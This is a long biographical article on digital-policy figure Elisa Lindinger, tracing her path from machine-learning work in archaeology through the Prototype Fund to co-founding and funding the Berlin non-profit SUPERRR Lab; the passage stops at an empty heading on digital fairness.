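# Elisa Lindinger: from Open Knowledge Foundation Germany to co-founding SUPERRR Lab

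## Archaeology, computing and the move to civic technology

Elisa Lindinger is a German archaeologist by training who works on digital policy. She directed the Prototype Fund, a public grant programme for open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share). In 2019 she and Julia Kloiber founded the Berlin non-profit SUPERRR Lab, which they still run together. Her career is relevant to debates on AI policy because she worked with machine learning long before she began to comment on it and has since helped decide which software receives public money. She now criticises the way organisations adopt generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content from patterns learned in training data). Her post on the subject went viral on LinkedIn, according to an interview article on HackerNoon, and civil-society groups regularly ask her to speak about it.

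### Training and fieldwork

Lindinger trained as a prehistoric archaeologist, a field she described to HackerNoon as very niche and very data-driven. It led her to statistics, databases and machine learning, and gradually from archaeology into computer science. The fullest account of these years is re:publica's *Elisa Lindinger*, a speaker profile from the Berlin conference on digital society. It lists studies of 3D scanning for artefacts and of machine learning for archaeological data, then two research databases for projects in Sudan. A second version, on the 2018 conference site, adds that she worked as an archaeologist in South Africa as well as Sudan, but names no site or employer. Neither profile gives her university, degree or year of graduation, and neither does her current official biography, SUPERRR's *Elisa Lindinger*.

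The dates have to come from her academic work, which she signed as Elisabeth Lindinger. The link between the two names is firm for Sudan, because re:publica credits Elisa Lindinger with the database of the Musawwarat Graffiti Archive, and Elisabeth Lindinger signed the archive's own description of that database. For some earlier research on pottery in Saxony, the link is an inference. An Elisabeth Lindinger at the state's archaeological heritage office co-wrote papers on 3D scanning and machine learning, the same two subjects that re:publica lists for Elisa Lindinger. No biography mentions Saxony, but it is very unlikely that two archaeologists share both that name and that unusual pair of specialisms.

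### Sorting Bronze Age pots by computer

The Saxon heritage office in Dresden, the Landesamt für Archäologie Sachsen, bought a laser scanner in 2005. Reuter (2026) recounts in *20 Jahre in Drei Dimensionen* that archaeologists had until then relied on hand drawings of their finds, which were slow, expensive and influenced by the person drawing. According to the office, the new workstation could digitise up to 30 objects a day. From 2006 the office and Chemnitz University of Technology developed TroveSketch, a program that aligns and measures the 3D models and exports print-ready drawings. Lindinger wrote about the scanning method with the Chemnitz computer scientist Christian Hörr in 2008. She and Florian Innerhofer also wrote an article on the path from pencil sketch to 3D scan, which appears in a volume from the Landesamt für Archäologie Sachsen (2010).

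Once the office had many scans, the researchers could ask whether software might also sort the pots into types. Archaeologists group vessels by shape to date sites and trace contact between peoples, but two specialists may sort the same vessels differently. Hörr, Lindinger and Guido Brunnett, also of Chemnitz, presented their proposal at a conference in Budapest in April 2008. A Chemnitz computer science report followed (Hörr, Lindinger and Brunnett 2009), and the conference paper appeared as *New Paradigms for Automated Classification of Pottery* (Hörr, Lindinger and Brunnett 2011).

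Hörr and Brunnett describe the measuring procedure in detail in a companion paper, *Similarity Estimation on Ancient Vessels*, where they thank Lindinger for the data and for archaeological advice. The software first stands each scanned pot on its axis of rotation and lays a grid over the surface, with rows one to two millimetres high and 360 columns, one per degree. Each cell stores the distance from the axis to the outer wall. On a perfectly round pot all the distances in a row are equal, so a handle shows up as a narrow peak. The program removes such attachments, finds the most representative outline and takes measurements from it. Many of these are ratios, such as 100 times the greatest diameter divided by the total height, which is the same for large and small pots of the same shape. The result is 20 values for each vessel: seven absolute measurements, seven ratios and six other attributes,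 such as overall shape and the number of handles.

The team tested its methods on about 300 complete or reconstructed vessels from the Bronze Age cemetery of Kötitz. No consistent typology existed for them. The team used decision trees, which sort objects through a chain of questions, and neural networks, which adjust many numerical weights until their output matches the labels on the training examples. After several rounds of refinement, the team had 20 primary types, eight of them rare special forms, and about 35 secondary types.

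To rank the features, Hörr and Brunnett borrowed a measure from a standard decision-tree algorithm, C4.5. It starts from entropy, the degree to which a group of objects is mixed:

H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of vessels that belong to type x. Entropy is 1 for a group that is half cups and half bowls, and 0 for a group of only cups. Splitting a group by a feature, such as whether a vessel has a handle, lowers the entropy, and the size of the drop is the feature's information gain. Information gain alone would be too high for features with many possible values, so the algorithm divides it by a figure that grows with the number of subgroups the split creates. The result is called the gain ratio. Hörr and Brunnett calculated the similarity of two pots by averaging their similarity on each feature, weighted by the feature's gain ratio.

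Overall shape had the highest gain ratio, at 0.972, followed by the number of hold handles at 0.741. Total height scored only 0.310 and neck height 0.079, although such absolute measurements are usually the only ones archaeologists record. Overall shape alone determined the primary type in more than 97% of cases. When the researchers queried the database with a single pot, most of the closest matches were of the same type as that pot.

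Some of that agreement came from the method's design, because the team had derived the types from the same features that it then ranked, and the weights in the similarity score came from the type labels. People had also picked the 20 features. The method therefore still relied on human judgement, which its inventors had hoped to remove from classification, but it applied the same judgements to every pot and in a form that other archaeologists could check.

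The larger project behind this work ran from 2007 to 2009, funded by the German Research Foundation. It scanned more than 2,000 vessels from Kötitz, according to Reuter, and used the measurements to train neural networks. The networks showed that they could help with classification, but the office never used them widely because pots from other periods would have needed their own training sets, and producing enough scans was too laborious. Reuter thinks it still is, and the office uses no AI on its 3D finds today. Reuter adds that the project faced the same issues as today's debate on AI, including the need for large amounts of good data, some of it prepared by hand.

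In a more recent version of the technique, a deep-learning model described by the American Ceramic Society classified five types of Sue ware, an old Japanese stoneware, with an average accuracy of 93.2%. The model also shows which points on a vessel's surface most influenced each classification. It tended to confuse bowls with the bodies of lidded dishes, which human sorters might also find hard to tell apart.

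Judging by the thanks she received, Lindinger probably handled the archaeological side of the Saxon research, supplying the data on the vessels and knowing which differences between them mattered.

### Two databases for Sudan

Musawwarat es-Sufra lies 190 kilometres northeast of Khartoum. People scratched words and pictures into its walls from the Meroitic period (about 300 BCE to 400 CE) into Christian and Islamic times. The pictures show gods, humans and animals, and offer a rare view of how state and folk religion met, according to History of Information. Earlier researchers had recorded some of the graffiti. One photographed about 2,500 but did not collect descriptions of the pictorial ones, and the corpus as a whole stayed unpublished, according to Kleinitz's *Archival Work 2007-2014* (2014). Cornelia Kleinitz, an archaeologist at Humboldt University Berlin, began a new survey of the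 site's Great Enclosure in 2007. It has recorded several thousand graffiti, according to the Musawwarat Graffiti Archive's *Musawwarat Graffiti Project*.

Lindinger designed the database for this survey, and in 2012 she described it in the Musawwarat Graffiti Archive's *The Musawwarat Graffiti Project Database*. The database had to store photographs from several field seasons, with metadata recording each picture's size, who took it, and which wall, block or graffito it shows. It also had to hold descriptions of the graffiti, some in a fixed vocabulary and some in free text, so that researchers could compare them, and to supply a public website.

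The hard part was recording which drawings were on which stones. One block can carry several graffiti, and one graffito can spread over several blocks, which database designers call a many-to-many relationship. In a simple list of blocks with a column for "graffito", some blocks would need five such columns and some drawings would appear twice. The usual remedy is to keep blocks and graffiti in separate tables and add a third table that pairs each block with each graffito on it. The photographs were a further complication, since one might show a whole wall and the next a single animal. Lindinger gave each kind of architectural unit and each kind of graffiti unit its own table and connected the photographs to them.

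She built all this in Filemaker, a proprietary program, though she later ran a fund for open-source software. She chose it because most of the people entering data had no IT training, and Filemaker made it easy to design screens they could use without instruction. They could also make small changes themselves. Filemaker could also embed large numbers of images in the database, while other systems would only have linked to files stored elsewhere. The public can still see much of the result. In the Musawwarat Graffiti Archive's *Graffiti in Place Database*, visitors click through maps and photographs of the site down to a single block and the graffiti on it.

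The Musawwarat Graffiti Archive's list of team members does not include Lindinger. The list covers the people who built the public archive, so her absence is only weak evidence against her signed description of the research database.

Her second database was for Meroe, where the German Archaeological Institute was working on the pyramids as part of the Qatar-Sudan Archaeological Project. The re:publica profile does not specify what the database recorded. Graffiti are most likely, because Kleinitz led the institute's Meroe Pyramids Graffiti Project from September 2015 to December 2016, according to her curriculum vitae, Humboldt University's *Education, Positions and Fellowships*. If Lindinger's database belonged to that project, she would have had to solve much the same problem of drawings, stones and photographs. The database would also date from after her university post in Berlin, although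 re:publica places it before.

### HTW Berlin and the freelance years

That post was as a research associate in the IT department of HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, where Lindinger helped to set up a research centre for culture and computer science. The centre was new in May 2013, when the university offered tours of its lab during an annual conference on the subject. The conference programme, HTW Berlin's *Culture and Computer Science* (2013), lists Lindinger as co-leader of a beginners' workshop on the digital humanities, the use of computing in fields such as history and archaeology. She led it with Robert Casties of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, who looked after the technology of the Musawwarat archive. The next day she chaired the opening session at the Pergamon Museum.

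A year later she was one of the conference's three scientific directors, alongside Regina Franken-Wendelstorf and Jürgen Sieck. HTW Berlin's *Culture and Computer Science* (2014) lists the same topics as the previous year, with one substantive addition, ethics in culture and computer science. There is no record of who proposed it. The three directors also edited the proceedings. *Kultur und Informatik* collected the 2013 papers, on subjects such as museum apps and interactive documentaries, and Franken-Wendelstorf and colleagues followed with a volume on reality and virtuality in 2014. A research group at HTW Berlin still gives the research centre as its visiting address.

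Lindinger worked as a freelancer afterwards, or perhaps partly at the same time. Her biographies mention this briefly and name no clients.

### Open Knowledge Foundation Germany

Lindinger then decided, in the words of re:publica, "to change course", and joined Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit association that campaigns for transparency and citizens' participation in public life. It brings together activists and specialists in science, IT and politics, and has a community of volunteers.

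*Solving problems digitally* (van Treel, 2021) explains that the association uses "open knowledge" to mean publicly available information that anyone may use, reuse and share without restriction. The definition excludes personal information. Open data applies the same idea to data sets, such as a city budget published as a table that anyone may download and republish. Showing the figures only on a poster in the town hall would not make them open data. Open-source software extends the same permissions to code. The argument for all three is democratic, because citizens can judge the state's actions only if they can find out about them.

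Civic tech is the practical side of this. It consists of software and data projects that serve citizens, often built by volunteers or non-profits. One example is the association's portal FragDenStaat ("ask the state"), which helps people put questions to politicians and public authorities and publishes the answers so that others can find them later. The association also trains children and young people to understand digital technology, and it oversees the Prototype Fund with money from the federal research ministry.

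Lindinger worked there on open data, open source and open government, which aims to make public administration more transparent and easier to take part in. SUPERRR says she led civic tech projects at the association in addition to the Prototype Fund, but does not name them. Her re:publica profile also lists fundraising for tech projects and organising community events. She told HackerNoon that she enjoyed the work but was bothered by the question of what it was all for. "Openness is not a goal for me. It's a tool," she said. This view is consistent with her choice of Filemaker as an archaeologist, which she made because it suited the people who had to use it, and it later became a reason for founding her own organisation.

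None of her biographies dates her move to the association. She must have moved after the Berlin conference of May 2014, the last dated record of her at HTW Berlin, and before re:publica 2018. According to re:publica, she and Adriana Groh spoke there for the Prototype Fund about what holds small technology projects back and what helps them succeed.

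## How the Prototype Fund worked and what Lindinger did there

The Prototype Fund gave small public grants to people who wanted to write open-source software and had no company or institute behind them. Funders in Germany had until then mainly supported established organisations, according to the Prototype Fund's *Zwischenbericht in 7 Grafiken* (2018), an evaluation of the first round that Lindinger co-wrote. The report describes the fund as the first German programme for self-employed software developers. Of 12 first-round projects in its survey, eight had never applied for a grant before and only one had received a grant.

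According to its staff, the fund began by chance. At a panel discussion, a software enthusiast told an official from the federal research ministry that the state should pay for open source. The official liked the idea, and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany soon joined the talks because it knew how to raise money and write grant applications. The programme started in May 2016 (Leu and Kreil 2025, *Software Sprint "Prototype Fund"*). Julia Kloiber, later Lindinger's partner at SUPERRR Lab, was one of the fund's founders, according to re:publica's *Julia Kloiber* and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Julia Kloiber*. Lindinger's own biographies say she ran the fund but do not call her a founder.

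Formally, the fund was a research project. The ministry paid the association to study how the state should fund open source, and the association gave out grants as part of that study. This is why the fund evaluated itself so often.

### From application to Demo Day

Under a 2023 Prototype Fund call, applicants had to be adults living in Germany who were self-employed or had partial leave from their employer. Teams had to form a simple partnership for the length of the grant, and companies and institutions could not apply. The fund invited only individuals in its first round, but many applicants preferred to work together, so it opened the programme to small teams.

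Applicants first filled in an online form, which had seven simple questions in the first round. They did not have to send a detailed budget or post any documents. Only those the fund proposed for a grant wrote a full application, and staff helped them with it in a workshop.

In *Zwischenevaluation des Prototype Fund*, Schulze Schleithoff (2025) describes how selection worked in the last two rounds. Staff of the association and of the German Aerospace Center, which administers grants for the ministry, screened the applications. A jury of ten then chose the projects, and the ministry had to approve the choice. In the tenth round, the jury proposed 30 of 300 applications, and for one of them the ministry set conditions that the jury had never discussed. The applicant dealt with the conditions, but the ministry still asked her to withdraw because it had found the project ineligible, according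 to the Prototype Fund.

Each project could receive up to €47,500 over six months. The fund paid for hours worked, not milestones, so a developer who hit a technical problem or changed the plan after talking to users did not lose money. But the Prototype Fund's *Zwischenevaluation der 8. Runde* lists complaints that the ministry's approval often arrived only when the project was due to start, that money did not come monthly, and that tax offices disagreed on whether grantees owed income tax on it.

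Teams also had to share the sum among their members. The eighth round supported 17 projects involving 52 people. Even if every project had received the maximum, the funding would have averaged about €15,500 per person for half a year, before tax and expenses. Team members usually had to earn money elsewhere too, which left them less time for the project.

Grantees met at a kick-off workshop, wrote a short progress update every two weeks and joined group calls. They could also get four hours of individual coaching on topics such as project management or interface design. In the last two rounds, 38 of 47 projects took up the coaching, though 21 did not use all their hours. One first-round team said coaching had shown them that their original interface idea made no sense.

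In return, grantees had to publish their code under a free-software licence. In the last two rounds they most often chose the GPL or AGPL, which require anyone who passes on a modified version to publish it on the same terms. At the end they presented their prototypes at a Demo Day in Berlin.

Competition was hardest at the start:

| Round | Grant period | Applications | Projects funded | Share funded |
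|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2017 | 479 | 16 | 3.3% |
| 8 | September 2020 to February 2021 | 385 | 17 | 4.4% |
| 15 | March to August 2024 | 209 | 22 | 10.5% |
| 16 | September 2024 to February 2025 | 327 | 25 | 7.6% |

Over all 16 rounds the fund received 4,228 applications and supported 387 projects with €16.6 million, or about €43,000 each.

In the first round, the jury favored civic tech over software infrastructure. Civic tech received 11 of the 16 grants and infrastructure only three, although infrastructure had slightly more applications (211 to 206). Women submitted 32 of the 479 applications and made up four of the 23 people funded. Their share of grantees later averaged about 24%, then fell to 10% in round 15 and recovered to 22% in round 16.

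### Lindinger's time as director

Lindinger was at the fund by August 2017, when she gave a talk at FrOSCon, an open-source conference near Bonn, on who funds open source, how and why. The conference programme lists her only as working for the fund. By May 2018 she was leading the fund, according to re:publica, where she and Adriana Groh gave the talk on small technology projects. She therefore became director between those dates, unless the FrOSCon programme left out her title.

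She was still director when the fund's focus was "Artificial Intelligence beyond the hype", a phrase from her profile on Speakerinnen, a directory of women speakers that the fund supported in its first round. The focus matches the fifth round, whose theme was machine learning. According to the Prototype Fund, the fourth round ran from September 2018 to February 2019, so the fifth would have started in March 2019, with applications in the second half of 2018.

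Groh succeeded her as director. re:publica's *Adriana Groh*, on the 2019 conference site, calls Groh the director, but it mentions the pandemic, so someone must have edited it later. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *We are 27 activists, policy specialists & developers* confirms that Groh was in charge by August 2021. Lindinger most likely handed over in 2019, the year she co-founded SUPERRR Lab. A later re:publica biography puts her directorship in the past tense but still describes her as part of Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, so she did not leave the association at once.

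Other people did much of the work that Lindinger, as a director, might get credit for. Fiona Krakenbürger, the programme manager, advised the funded teams and coordinated their projects, according to re:publica's *Fiona Krakenbürger*. The themes of the first four rounds came from *Begleitforschung zum Prototype Fund*, research by Lüdecke and Meyer of betterplace lab, a separate organisation. If selection worked then as it did later, Lindinger's team could sift applications, but the jury and the ministry made the final decision.

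The work clearly attributed to Lindinger is research and public argument. She wrote the first-round evaluation with Katharina Meyer, and her Speakerinnen profile lists the effect of funding on open-source communities as her research subject.

The machine-learning round is the first sign of Lindinger's professional interest in AI policy. The Prototype Fund's *Zwischenevaluation der 5. Runde* says the fund chose the theme partly because only a few developers seemed to have the necessary expertise, and lists restricted data sets among the reasons. Lindinger knew the problem of restricted data from the pottery research in Saxony. It is not known whether she proposed the theme.

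The fund stopped setting themes starting with the eighth round. The themes had helped it reach new people, but they had also narrowed its idea of innovation and made the applications less varied. Interest in AI grew without them. Schulze Schleithoff found that the share of applications mentioning large language models rose from 6.4% in round 12 to 13.8% in round 16.

### What became of the projects

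Lindinger and Meyer found that a year after the first round ended, all 16 projects still existed and three quarters were in regular use. Of the 12 projects in the survey, one was complete and 11 were continuing. Five of those 11 relied on volunteers, three had found further funding, and three depended on donations or small paid jobs.

Even so, the two authors identified the fund's main weakness. Six months left hardly any time to plan for what came next, and grantees struggled to find money for the stage after a prototype, when software works but is not yet reliable or widely used. Staff later admitted that nobody had worried much about whether projects would last when the fund was set up. That concern emerged from the fund's own research.

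In 2025, Schulze Schleithoff ran a stricter test by checking the public code of projects from the last two rounds. All were active just after their grants ended, but only half published any code more than two months later. Round 15 had ended almost ten months before the check, and 41% of its projects had published code more than six months after their grants ended. In interviews a few weeks after their grants ended, 18 of 24 grantees said they were still developing their software, mostly without pay, and only one had a new grant.

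The two evaluations are hard to compare. A project can exist for years without code changes, and a small tool may need none, so 41% is probably too low as a survival rate. But one trivial correction after six months counts as activity. Both evaluations also came from the organisation that ran the fund, although Schulze Schleithoff did not work directly with grantees. An outside evaluation, Technopolis Group's *Evaluation der Fördermaßnahme “Software-Sprint”* (2023), similarly concluded that the fund had reached people whom ordinary programmes miss but needed to do more to keep the resulting software in use.

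Law & Orga, software from Germany's Refugee Law Clinics, is a good example of how a project can last. The clinics, which give refugees free legal advice, already had money from Google and the Robert Bosch Stiftung before the Prototype Fund supported the software. They later won grants from two more foundations, the CMS-Stiftung and the Deutsche Stiftung für Engagement und Ehrenamt. Most of this money was for the clinics' work with refugees, and they paid for the software out of it. Law & Orga survived because it was needed by an organisation that could raise money for its own work, whereas the fund had been designed for people without such an organisation.

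Another route was to find an employer. A group of people who lived together built Collectives, an app for the open-source file-sharing system Nextcloud, to give themselves a shared place for notes and documents. Businesses needed the same thing, and the developers now work at Nextcloud, where they can maintain the app for companies as well as their own community.

The fund's staff do not think longer grants alone would solve the problem, because extra months do not help a programmer who lacks design skills or does not know how to find users. In early 2025 they argued that grantees should plan from the first day for what happens after the grant, that funders should pay team members who do not write code, and that projects need a second stage of funding. They also defended small grants for new ideas, because all software that needs maintenance was once a new idea, and people often know better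 than companies what their own communities need. One of their examples was a cancer patient designing a health-tracking app.

### Research on digital infrastructure

Lindinger studied the maintenance question in a second project. Digital infrastructure is the shared code that other software depends on, and volunteers maintain much of it. In 2018 the Ford Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded 13 research projects on the subject, according to the Ford Foundation's *Critical digital infrastructure research*. Lindinger, Katharina Meyer and Kloiber carried out one of them as the Implicit Development Environments research group. They asked how funders could better meet the needs of infrastructure projects, and how those needs differ from those of projects that build applications for end users.

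Their study, *Roadwork Ahead*, appeared in June 2020 and drew on 26 interviews with people in open-source projects. Asendorpf (2020) summarises the findings under the same title. Newcomers often spent more than a year reading mailing lists and code before they contributed anything. Established members saw this as proof of commitment, but it favoured people who had grown up with computers. Programmers also had to manage budgets, organise events and speak in public, which many found a burden. Some resisted formal decision-making because they thought it would limit their freedom.

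The researchers recommended that projects first identify the skills they lack and then look for people who have them. Funders could pay for professional facilitators or find sponsors to handle the accounts. Scholarships for under-represented groups would correct the imbalance only temporarily. The interviews can show how insiders experience open source, but they are weaker evidence of why other people leave or never join.

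Lindinger discussed the study in *Elisa Lindinger on Implicit Development Environments (IDE)* (2021), an episode of the Digital Infrastructure Fund podcast. Her first insight, she said, was "that there are no easy answers". She thought even open-source funders tend to ask whether a project is innovative, whether it can grow and why anyone needs another alternative. Infrastructure does poorly on these questions because its value lies in continuing to work. She compared infrastructure to plumbing, where repairing one pipe is not enough and "you have to look at the entire system".

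### The Sovereign Tech Fund

The largest German response to the maintenance problem came from Lindinger's former colleagues at Open Knowledge Foundation Germany. In October 2021 the foundation published a plan for a new public fund, the Sovereign Tech Fund. *Machbarkeitsstudie zur Prüfung eines Förderprogramms für offene digitale Basistechnologien* (2021) argued that companies use open-source components everywhere but contribute too little to their upkeep, because each user expects someone else to do it. It cited a survey in which core developers spent only about a quarter of their time on new development and the rest on bug reports, code review, documentation, security updates and other support work.

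Unlike the Prototype Fund, the proposed fund would seek out critical software itself as well as accept applications. It would also pay much more, at €50,000 to €500,000 per project over 6 to 24 months, with a total budget of about €10 million a year. Groh later co-founded the Sovereign Tech Fund with the economics ministry, according to re:publica's *Adriana Groh*, and Katharina Meyer became its head of research, according to Meyer's author biography. A pilot phase then tested the study's main assumptions, according to the Sovereign Tech Fund's evaluation.

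Groh, Meyer, Krakenbürger and Eileen Wagner wrote the study. The credits don't name Lindinger, but they thank three other people and 37 unnamed participants in workshops and a survey. She could have been one of the 37, but there is no evidence for it. She had worked with Groh, Meyer and Krakenbürger at the Prototype Fund, and Wagner had collaborated on *Roadwork Ahead*, an earlier piece of research. It is reasonable to think that some ideas from *Roadwork Ahead* reached the study through these colleagues, but the Sovereign Tech Fund was not Lindinger's project.

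### The Prototype Fund since 2025

The 16th and last round of the original programme ended in February 2025, and the research project behind it ended that April. The project's final report is dated September 2025 and was added to the repository of the German National Library of Science and Technology in February 2026.

The fund continues in a new form, still under Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and the research ministry. Applications for the first new cohort opened in late 2024, and staff had read 257 applications by early February 2025. According to netzpolitik.org, the new programme offers larger grants and concentrates on data security and software infrastructure. It therefore now favours an area that won only three grants in the first round. The Prototype Fund (2024) still funds only the development of free and open-source software and excludes hardware. It also remains a fund for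 new ideas, and its staff advise people who mainly want money for maintenance to find another funder.

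## SUPERRR Lab: founding, money, programmes and Lindinger's role

Lindinger saw openness as only a tool, so she and Julia Kloiber wanted to work directly towards a more just society. They founded SUPERRR Lab in 2019 because, she told HackerNoon, "we didn't really have a space in an existing organization".

Kloiber had a similar background. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, besides the Prototype Fund, she had co-founded the civic tech network Code for Germany and had worked with the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She is also a partner at Ashoka Germany, which supports social entrepreneurs.

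In Open Future's *Developing, maintaining and caring for new structures* (2022), Lindinger argued that civil-society groups spend most of their time reacting to the latest harm and should also produce "bold visions" of their own. She also made her complaint about openness more precise, saying that equal access to power matters as much as equal access to knowledge. Even when a data set is open to everyone, a company with analysts and lawyers can do far more with it than a tenants' association can.

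Openness is still part of SUPERRR Lab's charitable purpose. Its annual activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2025*, describes the aim as a just digital transformation built on open infrastructure and free access to knowledge.

One early campaign taught Lindinger how little a good list of demands can achieve. When the pandemic began, offices and schools turned to Zoom and other commercial services although free alternatives existed. Lindinger and her team worked with other organisations on four demands, which she set out in a podcast of the Free Software Foundation Europe, FSFE's *Transcript of SFP#10*:

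- Politicians should involve digital civil society in decisions on technology from the start.
- The state should fund that civil society better.
- Software paid for with public money should be open source and serve the public good.
- The state should build public digital infrastructure, much as it builds roads.

Almost 80 organisations from Germany, Austria and Switzerland signed. Lindinger had expected at least a discussion and said it was sad that none followed. She concluded that groups like hers had to take part in policy-making themselves and repeat their points until politicians could no longer ignore them. In the autumn of 2021, SUPERRR began talks with the federal justice ministry on the design of digital public spaces, according to *Rebooting*, an interview with the organisation (Winchell, 2023).

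### Feminist digital policy as a method

SUPERRR calls its approach feminist digital policy. In BMZ Digital.Global's *5 Questions for…Elisa Lindinger, Co-Founder SUPERRR Lab*, an interview for the German development ministry, Lindinger said that to her, feminist means "reducing injustices and redistributing power". The feminism is intersectional, meaning it looks at how sexism, racism, poverty and other disadvantages combine, so it covers many problems that are not specific to women.

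In March 2025 Lindinger explained the approach for almost an hour on Purple Code, a podcast by researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Her main point was that digital policy must be treated as social policy, according to HSLU's *New Purple Code Episode with Elisa Lindinger* (2025), a summary from the Lucerne university where one of the hosts works. She argued that policymakers should think about the future in a way that leads to laws that benefit everyone and do not harm people who are already disadvantaged. She also asked how civil society could "define our own playing field" instead of answering other people's stories about technology. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Purple Code* describes the podcast as being about "the systems of oppression behind digital technologies", so the setting was friendly, and guest and hosts started from the same premise.

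The most detailed statement of the method is a set of 12 Feminist Tech Principles, which SUPERRR wrote with activists, educators, writers, technologists and designers and published by June 2022. A card deck accompanies them. The first principle connects climate action, colonial structures and social equity, and under it designers should question what a technical solution optimises for. The tenth is about consent, which Kloiber told Open Future has to be voluntary, informed and reversible. By that standard, a website that lets visitors accept cookies with one click but hides the option to refuse three menus down does not have their consent.

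This is in some tension with Kloiber's criticism that technology regulation defends individual rights while neglecting the structures of power in society, since consent is an individual decision. A user who freely agrees to share her contacts or genetic data can still expose friends and relatives who were never asked. Consent cannot protect these people, so the principles on equity and participation have to.

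### Legal form and money

SUPERRR Lab is a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status. Lindinger and Kloiber are its co-managing directors, and both can act for the company. It belongs to the network European Digital Rights and to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which goes to court over civil liberties. SUPERRR Lab's entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) gives these details and the company's finances for 2025.

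Donations that year came to between €830,001 and €840,000. The register names five donors:

| Donor | Amount in 2025 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Luminate | €220,001 to €230,000 | Core funding for futures work and policy |
| Stiftung Mercator | €130,001 to €140,000 | Core funding for a shift towards civil-society foresight |
| Oak Foundation | €120,001 to €130,000 | Networking and support for European organisations working on digital violence |
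| Ford Foundation | €110,001 to €120,000 | Core funding for policy and futures work |
| Open Society Foundations | €70,001 to €80,000 | Core funding for networking, policy and advocacy |

The five foundations gave between 77% and 84% of all donations, and Luminate alone gave more than a quarter. The federal ministry then responsible for the environment and consumer protection also gave SUPERRR a grant of €140,001 to €150,000 for its digital fairness project. Commercial work was the third-largest source of income, but the register has no figure for it. SUPERRR had no income from membership fees.

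This funding makes SUPERRR vulnerable. If Luminate changed its priorities, SUPERRR would have to replace a quarter of its donations, and it has no paying members to fall back on. Foundations can also influence what a non-profit works on without giving orders, because staff know which subjects attract money. The purposes in the table closely match SUPERRR's programme, but the accounts don't show whether the donors steer the programme or SUPERRR simply applied to foundations with similar aims. In SUPERRR's favour, four of the five grants are core funding, which pays for the organisation as a whole and leaves it more freedom than project money would. SUPERRR also declares that it lobbies only in its own interest and not on commission.

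In the FSFE podcast, Lindinger called it problematic that digital civil society does its advocacy in its free time, relying on crowdfunding and donations. She proposed a publicly funded foundation under public law that would pay to develop and maintain technology in the public interest, and would be more willing to take risks than ordinary public procurement. For groups that criticise the government, such a foundation would replace one dependence with another, although much would depend on how far ministers could interfere.

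She also told FSFE that open-source projects find it especially hard to get outside money for posts such as finance and community management. Core funding has helped SUPERRR avoid some of this difficulty. Open Society first gave it structural funding in 2022, and in 2025 SUPERRR created a people management post, gave the whole team speaker training and drew up rules on combining a job with care work.

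SUPERRR spent between €60,001 and €70,000 on lobbying in 2025, equal to roughly 7% of its donations and federal grant combined. The work equalled one full-time job, shared by Lindinger, Kloiber and Lisa Ama Schrade. Lindinger is therefore one of the three people who present SUPERRR's positions to parliament and government. Other colleagues lead much of the programme work.

### Digital violence

Hannah Lichtenthäler leads the project on digital violence. The term covers hate speech, the publication of private information, intimate images shared without consent, and "stalkerware", software for spying on another person's phone. SUPERRR Lab argues in *Digital Violence* that these acts are part of the same pattern as physical and psychological abuse. A man who tracks his partner's phone is usually controlling her in other ways too, and a technical fix will not end the control.

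This is why the organisation invited people with very different jobs to its second Digital Futures Gathering in October 2025. SUPERRR planned the two-day programme with four co-convenors, and 55 people from across Europe took part. Some worked in women's shelters, some ran hotlines or apps for people affected by violence, and others specialised in platform regulation. The first gathering brought more than 50 researchers and activists to Berlin, according to Aspiration, the non-profit that helped organise it.

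Afterwards SUPERRR gave several participants "Community Flash Grants", small sums to carry out ideas from the meeting. It did not give the amounts in its activity report and has not published the results. The documented outcome so far is a network, and the Oak Foundation's money was for that kind of networking.

### Data work

Data workers label the examples from which AI systems learn and remove violent or illegal posts from social media. SUPERRR has connected them with each other and with unions, researchers and politicians. In March 2023 it co-hosted a summit of content moderators in Berlin with the British legal non-profit Foxglove, the union ver.di and Aspiration. Moderators in Germany published a manifesto, and SUPERRR contributed to a hearing on their working conditions in the Bundestag's digital committee. SUPERRR Lab's *Superrr News* lists both. In 2024 moderators, data workers and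 works council members from Kenya and Germany met in Nairobi and drew up joint demands.

In *Data Work*, Rim Melake gives the fullest account of the following year. Melake is a SUPERRR fellow who worked on the project, so this is an insider's view. In January 2025 the organisation presented the demands at a round table with Siasa Place, a Kenyan partner, and GIZ, the German development agency. Workers in Kenya and Germany had much the same complaints: low pay, outsourcing, poor health protection and little recognition. But their legal positions differed, with different contracts, experience with unions and risks if they spoke out. Joan Kinyua, who had been at the Nairobi meeting, announced at the round table the Data Labelers Association, which she had founded with other Kenyan workers.

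SUPERRR also explored legal approaches. Clothing companies increasingly have to check working conditions at their suppliers, and SUPERRR discussed with experts on the clothing trade and researchers from the Weizenbaum Institute whether the same idea would work for AI. Melake describes a workshop on the subject in May 2025 with the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and Eva Kocher of Viadrina University. One obstacle is that most data workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which hide conditions from anyone checking a supply chain and stop workers from proving their experience to the next employer.

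That second difficulty came up at a two-day assembly in Berlin in September, which SUPERRR organised with the Data Workers' Inquiry, a Weizenbaum Institute project that pays data workers to research their own industry. Participants discussed founding a union and creating vocational certificates for skills learned on the job, but neither idea had gone beyond discussion by the end.

In the summer, TikTok announced that it would dismiss 150 people from its trust and safety team in Berlin and replace moderators with AI. Staff went on strike for several days at a time with ver.di's support, and SUPERRR backed them publicly. The union and the company reached an agreement by the end of the year. Melake thinks the jobs were more likely to go to cheaper outsourcing firms than to AI, because AI systems still need people to train and correct them. This is a good reason to expect some human work to remain,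 but it does not show how much, or where TikTok would have it done.

The most tangible result involved far fewer people. Former workers of the outsourcing company Sama, most of them migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs without pay. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator, learned of this through her research for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Milagros Miceli, who leads the Inquiry, says that it raised money together with SUPERRR and that Ranta helped eleven of the women get home. Miceli is a close partner of SUPERRR, but she gives a specific account and credits Ranta with the main part.

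Kloiber and Melake represent this work publicly. Lindinger shares responsibility for it as managing director, but the accounts of these events do not name her as an organiser.

### Digital fairness and children's rights

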